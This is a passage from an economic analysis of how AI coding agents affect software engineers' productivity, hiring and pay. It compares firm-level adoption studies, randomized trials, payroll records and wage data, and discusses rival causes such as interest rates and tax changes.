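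The margin of error for engineers is wide, since a firm with 100 of them could have lost 13 without the study detecting it. If output had also risen by the full 12%, output per engineer would be up 30%, which matches the rise in lines of code. The two extremes are unlikely to coincide, but the data don't exclude a substantial effect on engineers.

The 2.9% limit is tighter but less informative about engineers, because they are often a small share of a company's staff. Technical workers make up 12.6% of staff in the sample Raymond and Dillon (2026) assembled for *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. At a firm with that share, a 2.9% fall in total staff could mean losing 23% of technical workers and no one else.

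Raymond and Dillon studied 5,425 large firms that already paid for GitHub's code-hosting service. Each firm's contract had a review date set before GitHub launched its AI assistant, Copilot, for businesses. The review gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot, so firms with earlier dates tended to adopt it earlier, regardless of their hiring plans. Among firms whose adoption depended on this timing, technical hiring fell by 36%, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 65%. The fall was concentrated in coding-heavy jobs, especially junior ones. Departures didn't rise, and the total number of technical workers didn't detectably change.

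These results are compatible with Chen and Stratton's. Firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample hired about 2.5% of their headcount each month, or 30% a year. If technical hiring ran at the same rate, cutting it by 36% for a full year would shrink the technical staff by about 11%. That is less than 13.8%, the smallest change Chen and Stratton could have detected.

Raymond and Dillon also show why comparisons without such a natural experiment can mislead. In a simple comparison, firms that adopted Copilot had 1.8% more software engineers afterward, because they had already been growing. If growing firms also adopted agents sooner in Chen and Stratton's data, their method would understate the job losses. But people whom adopting firms didn't hire may have found work elsewhere, so a fall in hiring at those firms needn't mean an equal fall in jobs overall.

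### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Their average number of pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many.

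AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues estimated a gain of 46% when they compared developers who used AI with coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time, in early 2026. It could have come from AI that benefited everyone, such as automated reviewers, or from something else. The effect of AI therefore lies between a 46% increase and a doubling.

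Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further as they kept using it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But productive developers may also find more uses for AI, so heavy use could be partly a result of high output.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target for pull requests gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although the measure doesn't capture bugs that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain. They couldn't measure the value of the additional features.

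The extra code put pressure on reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Tokens were cheap compared with engineers. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. That comes to between $37 and $61 per extra pull request, depending on how much of the increase in pull requests AI caused. An engineer who earned $16,000 a month and produced 21 pull requests in that time would cost about $750 per pull request. This comparison understates the cost of the extra pull requests, because people still had to direct the agents and check the results,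 but the gap suggests that people's time limited this company's output much more than the price of compute did.

### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

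| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside a developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |

Agents that work without supervision add more commits. All the tools together raise commits by about 180%, but releases by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate a substitution elasticity of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor replacement for the effort needed to turn it into a product. If one stage produces G times as much as before and people put the same effort into the next one, the next stage produces

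[0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

times as much as before. A doubling at one stage becomes a 43% gain at the next, then 25%, then 17%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%, and releases, five stages after the code itself, by about 9%.

The model is rough, and Demirer and colleagues call its estimates suggestive. It assumes that developers don't shift time from writing code to later stages, though they have good reason to. Agents also help directly with some later stages, so their effects on commits and pull requests are larger than the model predicts from lines of code alone.

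The gains shrink further when measured by how much people use the software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the app stores Demirer and colleagues examined. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or people may not have time to discover them. Either way, another app appears to be worth little, which limits how much extra apps can raise developers' pay. But app stores leave out internal and business software, where demand may be stronger.

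### Why the estimates range from 12% to 180%

| Study | Who adopts AI | Effect on code | Effect on finished output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | A whole firm | +20% to +30% | At most +12% |
| He and colleagues | Individual developers at one firm | +46% to +109% | Not measured |
| Demirer and colleagues | Individual developers on GitHub | +180% | +30% |

A firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely use the tool. If half of the engineers use an agent and produce 46% more pull requests, the firm's total rises by 23%, which matches Chen and Stratton's estimate. He and colleagues also studied an unusually favorable case, a company with no limit on tokens and many new projects. In the company's older code, the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant.

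Demirer and colleagues' figure averages each developer's percentage gain, so occasional programmers count as much as full-time ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. With agents that work alongside a developer, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter 62%. The 62% figure is a better guide to how much professional labor AI adds.

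Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Part of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, but even subtracting all of it leaves most of the gain from AI.

The choice of output measure matters most. Two studies with very different samples and methods, one by Chen and Stratton and the other by Demirer and colleagues, both find that finished work grew far less than code.

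### Randomized trials and their limits

Randomized trials avoid the problem that busy or enthusiastic developers adopt AI first. Early trials, which He and colleagues summarize, found that developers completed isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI.

METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, got a different result in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks in their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

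In its follow-up, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers from August 2025 on. The 10 who had taken part in the original trial were now 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so neither speedup was statistically significant.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The old result is therefore poor evidence about AI in late 2026, and the new one is not a precise replacement.

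Surveys are easier to run than trials but less reliable. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR illustrates the difference with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. Even the estimates of value may be too high, since METR's own staff, who know how inaccurate such estimates can be, reported the smallest gains of any group.

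### Scarce reviewers and engineers' pay

Suppose AI adds 12% to finished output, the largest increase consistent with Chen and Stratton's results, and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. If AI did the extra work alone, it would be like adding 12 engineers for every 100, and pay would fall by about 7%. If engineers were still involved in all of the work and each finished 12% more, pay would rise by about 4%. Measuring output in lines of code instead would roughly double both pay changes.

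None of these studies measures pay, so they can't show which of the two happened. A comparison of firms, like the comparison of Israeli occupations, would miss a fall in pay that affected every firm.

Faster coding saves less time when much of a project is other work. Suppose a project takes an engineer 12 weeks, with 6 weeks of coding and 6 weeks of reviewing, testing and planning. If AI makes coding three times faster, coding takes 2 weeks and the project takes 8, a third less than before. Even instant coding would only halve the original 12 weeks. If coding takes 2 weeks but AI-written code is harder to check, so that the other work takes 8 weeks instead of 6, the project takes 10 weeks and the saving shrinks to a sixth.

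A hypothetical team of 12 engineers used to finish one project a week. If all of them can do every part of the work, they now finish 1.5 projects a week, with 3 of them coding and 9 doing the rest. But if only 6 can review, test and plan, the team still finishes one project a week, because coding takes up 2 of the other 6 engineers and leaves 4 with nothing to do. Hiring another engineer who can review, test and plan would add a sixth of a project each week, while hiring another coder would add nothing.

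AI complements the reviewers in this team and substitutes for the people who only write code. Competition between firms would tend to raise reviewers' pay and lower coders' pay until some coders learned to review or left the occupation. Code and finished projects grow at the same rate in this example, but in Chen and Stratton's data code grew faster. Some of the additional code must have been waiting for review or thrown away, or else each finished task contained more code than before.

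On real teams, many engineers both write and review code. The evidence on who gains from AI is mixed. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones got the productivity gains. He et al. found similar gains at most levels of seniority. If review does earn a premium, it should appear as higher pay for senior engineers relative to junior ones.

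Firms can also respond to a shortage of reviewers by reviewing less. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, even as the number of pull requests tripled. A firm that accepts quick approvals has little reason to pay more for careful reviewers.

### If agents also did the review

Agents already review a lot of code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of popular public projects on GitHub, found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. People may have looked at some of this code without leaving a comment.

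Agents haven't made human reviewers unnecessary, however. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests with a human review grew about 2.4-fold, even though their share of all pull requests fell. AI-written code may also need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests at their company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval.

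In Demirer and colleagues' model, agents' usable output can't exceed what people have time to check. If a reviewer can check four pull requests an hour, agents that write forty an hour add only four usable ones. Better agents can raise this limit by writing code that is easier to check, and the limit disappears if their work needs no checking.

Suppose 4 of the 6 weeks of non-coding work in the example are review, and agents take over both coding and review. Each project then needs only 2 weeks of a person's time, so the team of 12 could finish six projects a week. People good at reviewing would lose their advantage, and people good at deciding what to build would become scarce instead. Engineers who could do that remaining work might earn more, as long as customers wanted enough additional software. If agents took over the last 2 weeks as well, they would substitute for the whole team, and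 engineers' pay would depend on what the compute could earn elsewhere.

Automating review would also change where compute goes. The need for people to check code limits how much compute software can use, which gives chip owners a reason to rent to other occupations. If agents could reliably check their own work, software could use much more compute. The allocation could then become more concentrated in software, at the same time as engineers lost the protection that review gives them.

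## Payroll, job-posting and wage records: developers' jobs and pay

None of the adoption studies measured pay, but payrolls, job advertisements and government wage surveys record it. If AI labor is pushing down engineers' pay, the effect should eventually appear in these records. So far they show fewer jobs for young workers in occupations like software development and little change in those workers' base pay. The evidence on advertised pay and on wages in general is contradictory.

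### Fewer jobs for young developers

The most detailed records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, which is GPT-4's rating of how much of an occupation's work language models could affect.

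Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

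Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024.

The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. This matches Raymond and Dillon's finding that firms hired fewer technical workers after adopting Copilot but did not lose more of them. Employers did cite AI in 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of the total, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026). That share may overstate AI's role, because companies that hired too many people have a reason to blame AI.

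The 19% is the gap between employment changes in more and less exposed jobs, not a count of lost jobs. Of every 100 young workers in 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 in the other three. By June 2026, there were about 51 and 47, a total of 98. If the 4 extra workers in less exposed jobs would otherwise have been in exposed ones, their moves widen the gap by lowering the first number and raising the second. Without those moves, the gap would be 3.5%. Much of the gap could therefore reflect young people working in different jobs rather than being out of work, though a computer science graduate who ends up in a warehouse may still have lost a lot of income.

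### Little change in base pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates across age groups and levels of AI exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for young workers. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relationship with exposure, while starting pay for older hires rose modestly faster in exposed jobs. After ChatGPT's release, young software developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' pay, but the difference later shrank.

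One explanation is that pay adjusts slowly, so firms respond to lower demand by hiring fewer people. Universities did something similar when the Soviet mathematicians arrived. If this explanation is right, pay in exposed occupations could still fall later. Another possibility is that AI takes over expert tasks in some jobs and simple tasks in others, so its effects on pay cancel out.

The payroll records also exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares. If a software company substantially cut an engineer's total pay by granting fewer shares, the records would not show it.

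### What the controls do to the gap

Young workers in exposed occupations may simply work for firms in trouble. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. This comparison shows no gap if a firm cuts its young staff by 20% in every occupation, but it does show one if the firm cuts young programmers by 20% and keeps all its young salespeople.

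In the November 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison their main result and reported a 16% decline. The 2026 version uses better data on occupations, and its within-firm estimates still point to a decline but vary more with the sample. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

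Other controls compare occupations that are alike in some respect, such as how much they depend on interest rates. The table shows how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The first column uses firms in the data since 2018, and the second uses a larger set in the data since 2021.

| Control | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
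|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −19 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −17 points |
| Remote work | −15 points | −19 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points (weakly significant) | −6 points (not significant) |
| All three | −8 points (not significant) | −5 points (not significant) |

Only controlling for education changes the gap much, and there are two possible explanations. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the control removes a cause other than AI. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, the control removes part of AI's own effect. Depending on the explanation, the implied gap in the 2018 sample is between 9 and 18 points.

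ADP's customers also differ from the rest of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey, though the survey's margin of error runs from 7 to 35. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration, so the ADP result is more reliable for developers than for young office workers in general.

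### Denmark and the growing American firms

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours for about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (since retitled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*), found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of these occupations, and its margins of error exclude average effects larger than 1%.

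The Danish result is precise, but users saved only about 3% of their working time. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, a gain that small would change pay by at most about 2%, whether AI replaces workers or assists them. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 should therefore have had only small effects on pay, and the result is weak evidence about the coding agents that followed. Comparing workers whose employers encourage chatbots with those whose employers don't would also miss a fall in pay across the whole occupation.

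Apollo's *Jevons Paradox* (2026) describes a Ramp study of 21,559 American firms, in which those that adopted AI increased their staff by 10% over the next two years. Entry-level jobs rose by about 12% at the firms that spent heavily on AI. This is evidence against the idea that AI makes every firm hire fewer juniors. But firms that adopt AI are often growing already, as Raymond and Dillon found with Copilot, and they may take business and workers from firms that don't. Chen and Stratton's margin of error for engineering jobs is too wide to settle the question.

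### Apollo's study of 321 occupations

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found an effect on pay but none on employment, almost the opposite of the payroll study's conclusion. They used government wage data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Only 11 of these occupations counted as highly exposed, meaning that people had used Claude for at least half of the occupation's tasks, weighted by importance.

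Edlich and Slok then compared the change in real pay in those 11 occupations with the change in the other 310. Between the period before 2023 and the period since, average real pay grew 6.7 percentage points less in the exposed occupations. This is a single difference between the two periods, not a yearly slowdown. They infer that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs.

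The estimated loss was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations. For the highest-paid quarter it was 2.8% and not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a loss of about 8% to a gain of about 3%. High earners may have been unaffected, but the data don't rule out a substantial loss.

The table shows what happened in the five most exposed occupations between 2022 and 2024.

| Occupation | Employment | Real pay |
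|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| Medical records specialists | +0.1% | +2.1% |
| Market research analysts | +7.8% | +2.1% |

Programmers lost both jobs and pay, as one would expect if demand for their work fell. But American statistics count programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs, separately from software developers. Software developers are a much larger occupation and are not among the 11, so the result for programmers may not apply to engineers who design software.

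Pay can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. IT Home's *The real threat AI poses to the job market is harder raises, not unemployment* (2026) reports that real pay for radio announcers and disc jockeys, who have relatively low exposure to AI, fell 52% over the same two years.

The 6.7% estimate depends heavily on the cutoff of half of tasks. With a cutoff of 40%, it falls to 1.9%. With a cutoff of 60%, it falls to 1.7% and is no longer statistically significant. The main result is more than three times as large as either of these estimates, although Edlich and Slok write that it lies between them. Raising the cutoff to 60% reclassifies only four occupations (statistical assistants, software testers, financial analysts and database architects), so most of the estimated effect depends on how those four are classified.

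The 6.7-point gap also depends on the choice of years. From 2022 to 2024, pay fell by an average of about 1% in the ten of the 11 exposed occupations with published figures, and rose by an average of 0.4% across all 321 occupations. This gap is less than 1.5 points, so much of the 6.7 probably comes from the comparison with years before ChatGPT existed.

### A loss in one job or a gain in another

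Ifeng's *AI hasn't taken your job yet, but it is already hitting your wallet* (2026), a Chinese report on a September CNBC article, includes replies from three economists. One of them, Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, thinks AI may well hold down pay in some jobs but considers Apollo's sample too small to be convincing. He also says that companies that save money on software can spend it elsewhere, which raises demand for other workers, so part of the pay gap could reflect gains in other jobs.

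Suppose a programmer and an electrician both earn $50 an hour before AI. The table shows three things AI might do.

| Effect of AI | Programmer | Electrician | Programmer's pay relative to electrician's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers programmers' pay | $47.00 | $50.00 | 94% |
| Raises electricians' pay | $50.00 | $53.20 | 94% |
| Raises both, but electricians' more | $52.00 | $55.30 | 94% |

The gap between the two occupations is 6% in every case, although the programmer loses $3 an hour in the first and gains $2 in the third. Edlich and Slok nevertheless treat the whole gap as a loss when they estimate that exposed workers miss out on $28 billion a year, about $4,800 each. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) raises the same problem, noting that data center construction is increasing demand for electricians.

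But pay gains in other occupations probably don't explain most of Apollo's result. The 11 exposed occupations employ 3.7% of workers. If their pay fell by 6.7% and all of that money went to other workers, those workers would earn only about 0.3% more. The data center boom also explains little of it, because the study gives each occupation equal weight. A 10% raise in 10 of the other 310 occupations would add only about 0.3% to their average. To account for the whole gap, AI would need to have raised real pay by about 7% in the average unexposed occupation. Zipperer's objection to the sample size is more serious.

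Daron Acemoglu told CNBC that he had seen no convincing evidence that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group. He thinks many occupations don't yet widely use specialized AI tools. But he sees growing evidence that AI is affecting entry-level jobs. He expects it to affect pay more than employment in the United States, where people change jobs easily and the safety net is weak, so many displaced workers can't afford to wait for a job that pays as much as their old one.

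David Autor doubts the exposure measure itself because it doesn't distinguish between AI taking over the expert part of a job and the simple part, the difference that separated accounting clerks from inventory clerks. This matters in Apollo's table, where data entry keyers lost jobs but gained pay, like the accounting clerks, while programmers lost both. Slok had expressed a similar doubt in Apollo's *AI Exposure*, writing that the label means little until someone specifies which measure it refers to.

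### Advertised pay and software postings

Job advertisements seem to contradict Apollo's result. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that advertised pay in the most exposed American occupations rose by about 46% between the start of 2021 and 2026, compared with 25% in the least exposed. *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the gap began to widen in 2024.

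Demand for developers has also partly recovered. Software postings rose by almost 15% from February 2025 to October 2026, while postings overall fell by 7%. Software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior jobs accounted for 71% of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026.

The shift toward senior jobs is large enough to distort average advertised pay. In the most exposed occupations, entry-level jobs fell from 29% of postings in 2021 to 10% in 2026, while senior jobs rose from 22% to 47%. If entry-level jobs paid $80,000, mid-level jobs $120,000 and senior jobs $180,000 in both years, this shift alone would raise average advertised pay from about $122,000 to $144,000, or 19%.

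Indeed's own analysis is consistent with this. After ChatGPT's release, exposed jobs gained a 5.7% pay premium over other jobs. The premium fell to 4.7% when Indeed compared the same job titles over time, and to 2.4%, no longer clearly different from zero, when it also accounted for seniority.

Part of the remaining difference may be unrelated to AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that in the year to early 2026, advertised pay rose 2.9% for salaried jobs but only 1.7% for hourly ones. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, which tend to pay salaries.

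Even among senior jobs, advertised pay rose by 45% in exposed occupations and 28% in less exposed ones. The larger rise in exposed occupations could mean that people who can review AI's work have become scarce. It also agrees with the ADP data, in which starting pay rose faster for older hires. But Indeed calls the pattern by seniority only suggestive, because most of the estimates behind it are not statistically significant.

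*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), another study of job advertisements, found the opposite. It compared occupations near the top and bottom of the exposure ranking. Higher exposure was associated with an 8.7% decline in advertised pay and a 10.8% decline in starting pay, but no detectable change in employment. If the advertisements also shifted toward senior jobs, the decline in pay for comparable jobs would be even larger. The study used a different collection of postings from Indeed's, so the two results may differ partly because they cover different employers and jobs.

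Results from government wage data also conflict. Azar and colleagues found a 4.9% decline in wages. The Dallas Fed, part of the American central bank, found no relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth across 205 occupations. It also found that average weekly pay in computer systems design had risen 16.7% since the fall of 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, even though employment in the industry lagged.

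### When juniors disappear from the average

An industry's average pay can rise even when most of its workers take a pay cut. Suppose a team has four junior engineers who earn $80,000 and six senior engineers who earn $160,000, an average of $128,000. Over a few years, three juniors leave and aren't replaced, and the company cuts senior pay by 5% in real terms, to $152,000. The average rises 11%, to about $142,000, although no one got a raise and six of the remaining seven engineers earn less.

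Changes in the mix of jobs can also distort national pay averages downward. Technology and professional services have been cutting staff while restaurants, hotels and health care add jobs. This lowers average pay even if every job pays the same as before.

Records that follow the same people over time avoid both problems. For the team, they would show a 5% loss for each senior engineer. The closest American evidence is the ADP data on people who stayed at the same firm. Their base pay grew more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, a small sign of pressure on pay that would not show up in averages or advertisements.

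But following current employees leaves out the people the company never hired. To measure their losses, researchers would have to follow whole graduating classes, including computer science graduates who never became developers. Suppose 100 graduates would each have earned $80,000 as developers. If 80 still do and 20 take other jobs at $50,000, the class earns 7.5% less, although developers' pay hasn't changed. AI's first effect on skilled pay is more likely to be this kind of loss than a cut in salaries, because firms have so far adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

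Engineers' pay also normally rises with experience, so even records that follow the same people over time need a comparison group. If senior engineers' pay rises by 2% a year while similar people in other professions get 4%, AI may be slowing the growth of engineers' pay even though no one's pay has fallen.

### Rival causes

Several other changes affected software hiring at about the same time as AI, most obviously overhiring during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its earlier level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned relative employment to its earlier level by November 2022. The other 17 came after that, so the end of the boom can't easily explain them.

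This is less reassuring for software, where postings peaked in 2022. ADP Research found that the United States already employed fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Coding agents were not yet widely used, so something else must have caused much of the decline.

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The increase made it more expensive to finance software that would earn money only years later. Controlling for interest rates barely changed the ADP result, but the control uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects effects on industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect on software companies. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates began to fall.

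American tax law also changed in 2022, and companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. A company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers' salaries had no taxable profit under the old rules, but now it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed about $189,000 in tax. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. Restoring it may have contributed to the recovery in software postings, but can't easily explain why so few of the new jobs are for juniors.

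Offshoring is harder to rule out, because jobs that people can do from home can often move to another country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that people can't do remotely, so offshoring can't be the only cause. But they also mention a study of online professional profiles by Lambert and Schindler, in which the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker after accounting for remote work. Data on where companies hire would help separate the two causes, because offshoring moves junior jobs abroad, whereas AI may remove them in every country.

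The payroll pattern also holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations, so young people's share of exposed jobs is falling outside software too. This doesn't show that AI caused the decline among developers, since overhiring and taxes could explain the decline in software even if AI affected customer service.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the decline is that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work with it. The effect shrinks with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. Interest rates, taxes and overhiring would not obviously produce this pattern, so AI has probably reduced the hiring of young developers. However, the records are not enough to separate its contribution from that of the other causes.

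### Labor's share of income

In the second quarter of 2026, workers received 52.8% of the output of American non-farm businesses, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Real wages and salaries fell by 0.4% in the year to June. Both figures are consistent with AI holding down pay, but neither proves that it did.

Labor's share can fall while pay rises. If output per hour grows by 3% and real hourly pay by 1%, the share falls from 52.8% to about 51.8%. In Restrepo's model, the share shrinks toward zero while wages do not fall. Higher profits for chipmakers or a shift toward industries that employ few people would also lower labor's share. Older kinds of automation have been lowering it for decades.

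Labor's share of national income is also too broad a measure to detect a shock to one occupation, such as a large pay cut for developers. Even if Apollo's $28 billion were entirely a loss caused by AI, it would be only about 0.1% of the economy's roughly $32 trillion annual output.
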